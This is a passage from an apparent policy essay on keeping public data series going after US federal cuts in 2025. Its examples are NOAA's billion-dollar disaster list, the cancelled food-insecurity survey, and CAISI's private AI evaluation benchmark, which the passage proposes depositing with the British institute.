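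Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, just as they can check a shop price, but the public has no access to unreleased models. If CAISI's results on those models became unreliable, outsiders could not collect correct ones themselves.

### Copies of the data

In January and February 2025, American agencies took thousands of web pages and data sets offline, many of them to comply with President Trump's orders on gender and diversity. Librarians and volunteers had already started copying federal data. In February, Harvard Law School's library published a copy of the federal data catalogue, with more than 311,000 data sets, and a new group, the Data Rescue Project, kept track of what others had saved. A judge ordered health agencies to restore some of their pages.

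One well-known series could not be continued from a copy of its data alone. The federal agency NOAA kept a list of weather disasters that had each cost at least a billion dollars after adjusting for inflation, with 403 events from 1980 to 2024. In May 2025 NOAA announced that it would stop updating the list. The old entries stayed online, but adding new disasters required insurers' claims data, some of which is not public, and the rules for combining it with government figures.

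Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had run NOAA's disaster list. It resumed the list in October 2025 with the same method, and counted 14 disasters in the first half of that year, costing about $101 billion. The gap closed because insurance claims from the storms still existed and because Smith was willing to continue. The Department of Agriculture's yearly survey of food insecurity, which it cancelled in September 2025, had neither advantage. The earlier results survive, but the answers that families would have given that December can't be recovered.

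Copies would have preserved CAISI's deleted description of its testing agreements, which now survives in news reports. They would also let outsiders continue part of the series. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report are public, and anyone can download the Chinese models. But outsiders would lack the ninth benchmark, which is CAISI's private software test, and the center's access to American models with some safeguards switched off.

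CAISI could deposit the private test, its software and the record of every run with the British institute. The deposit would have to remain confidential, and the two institutes would need to agree on when the British could use it. Two missed quarterly releases in a row would be a reasonable trigger.
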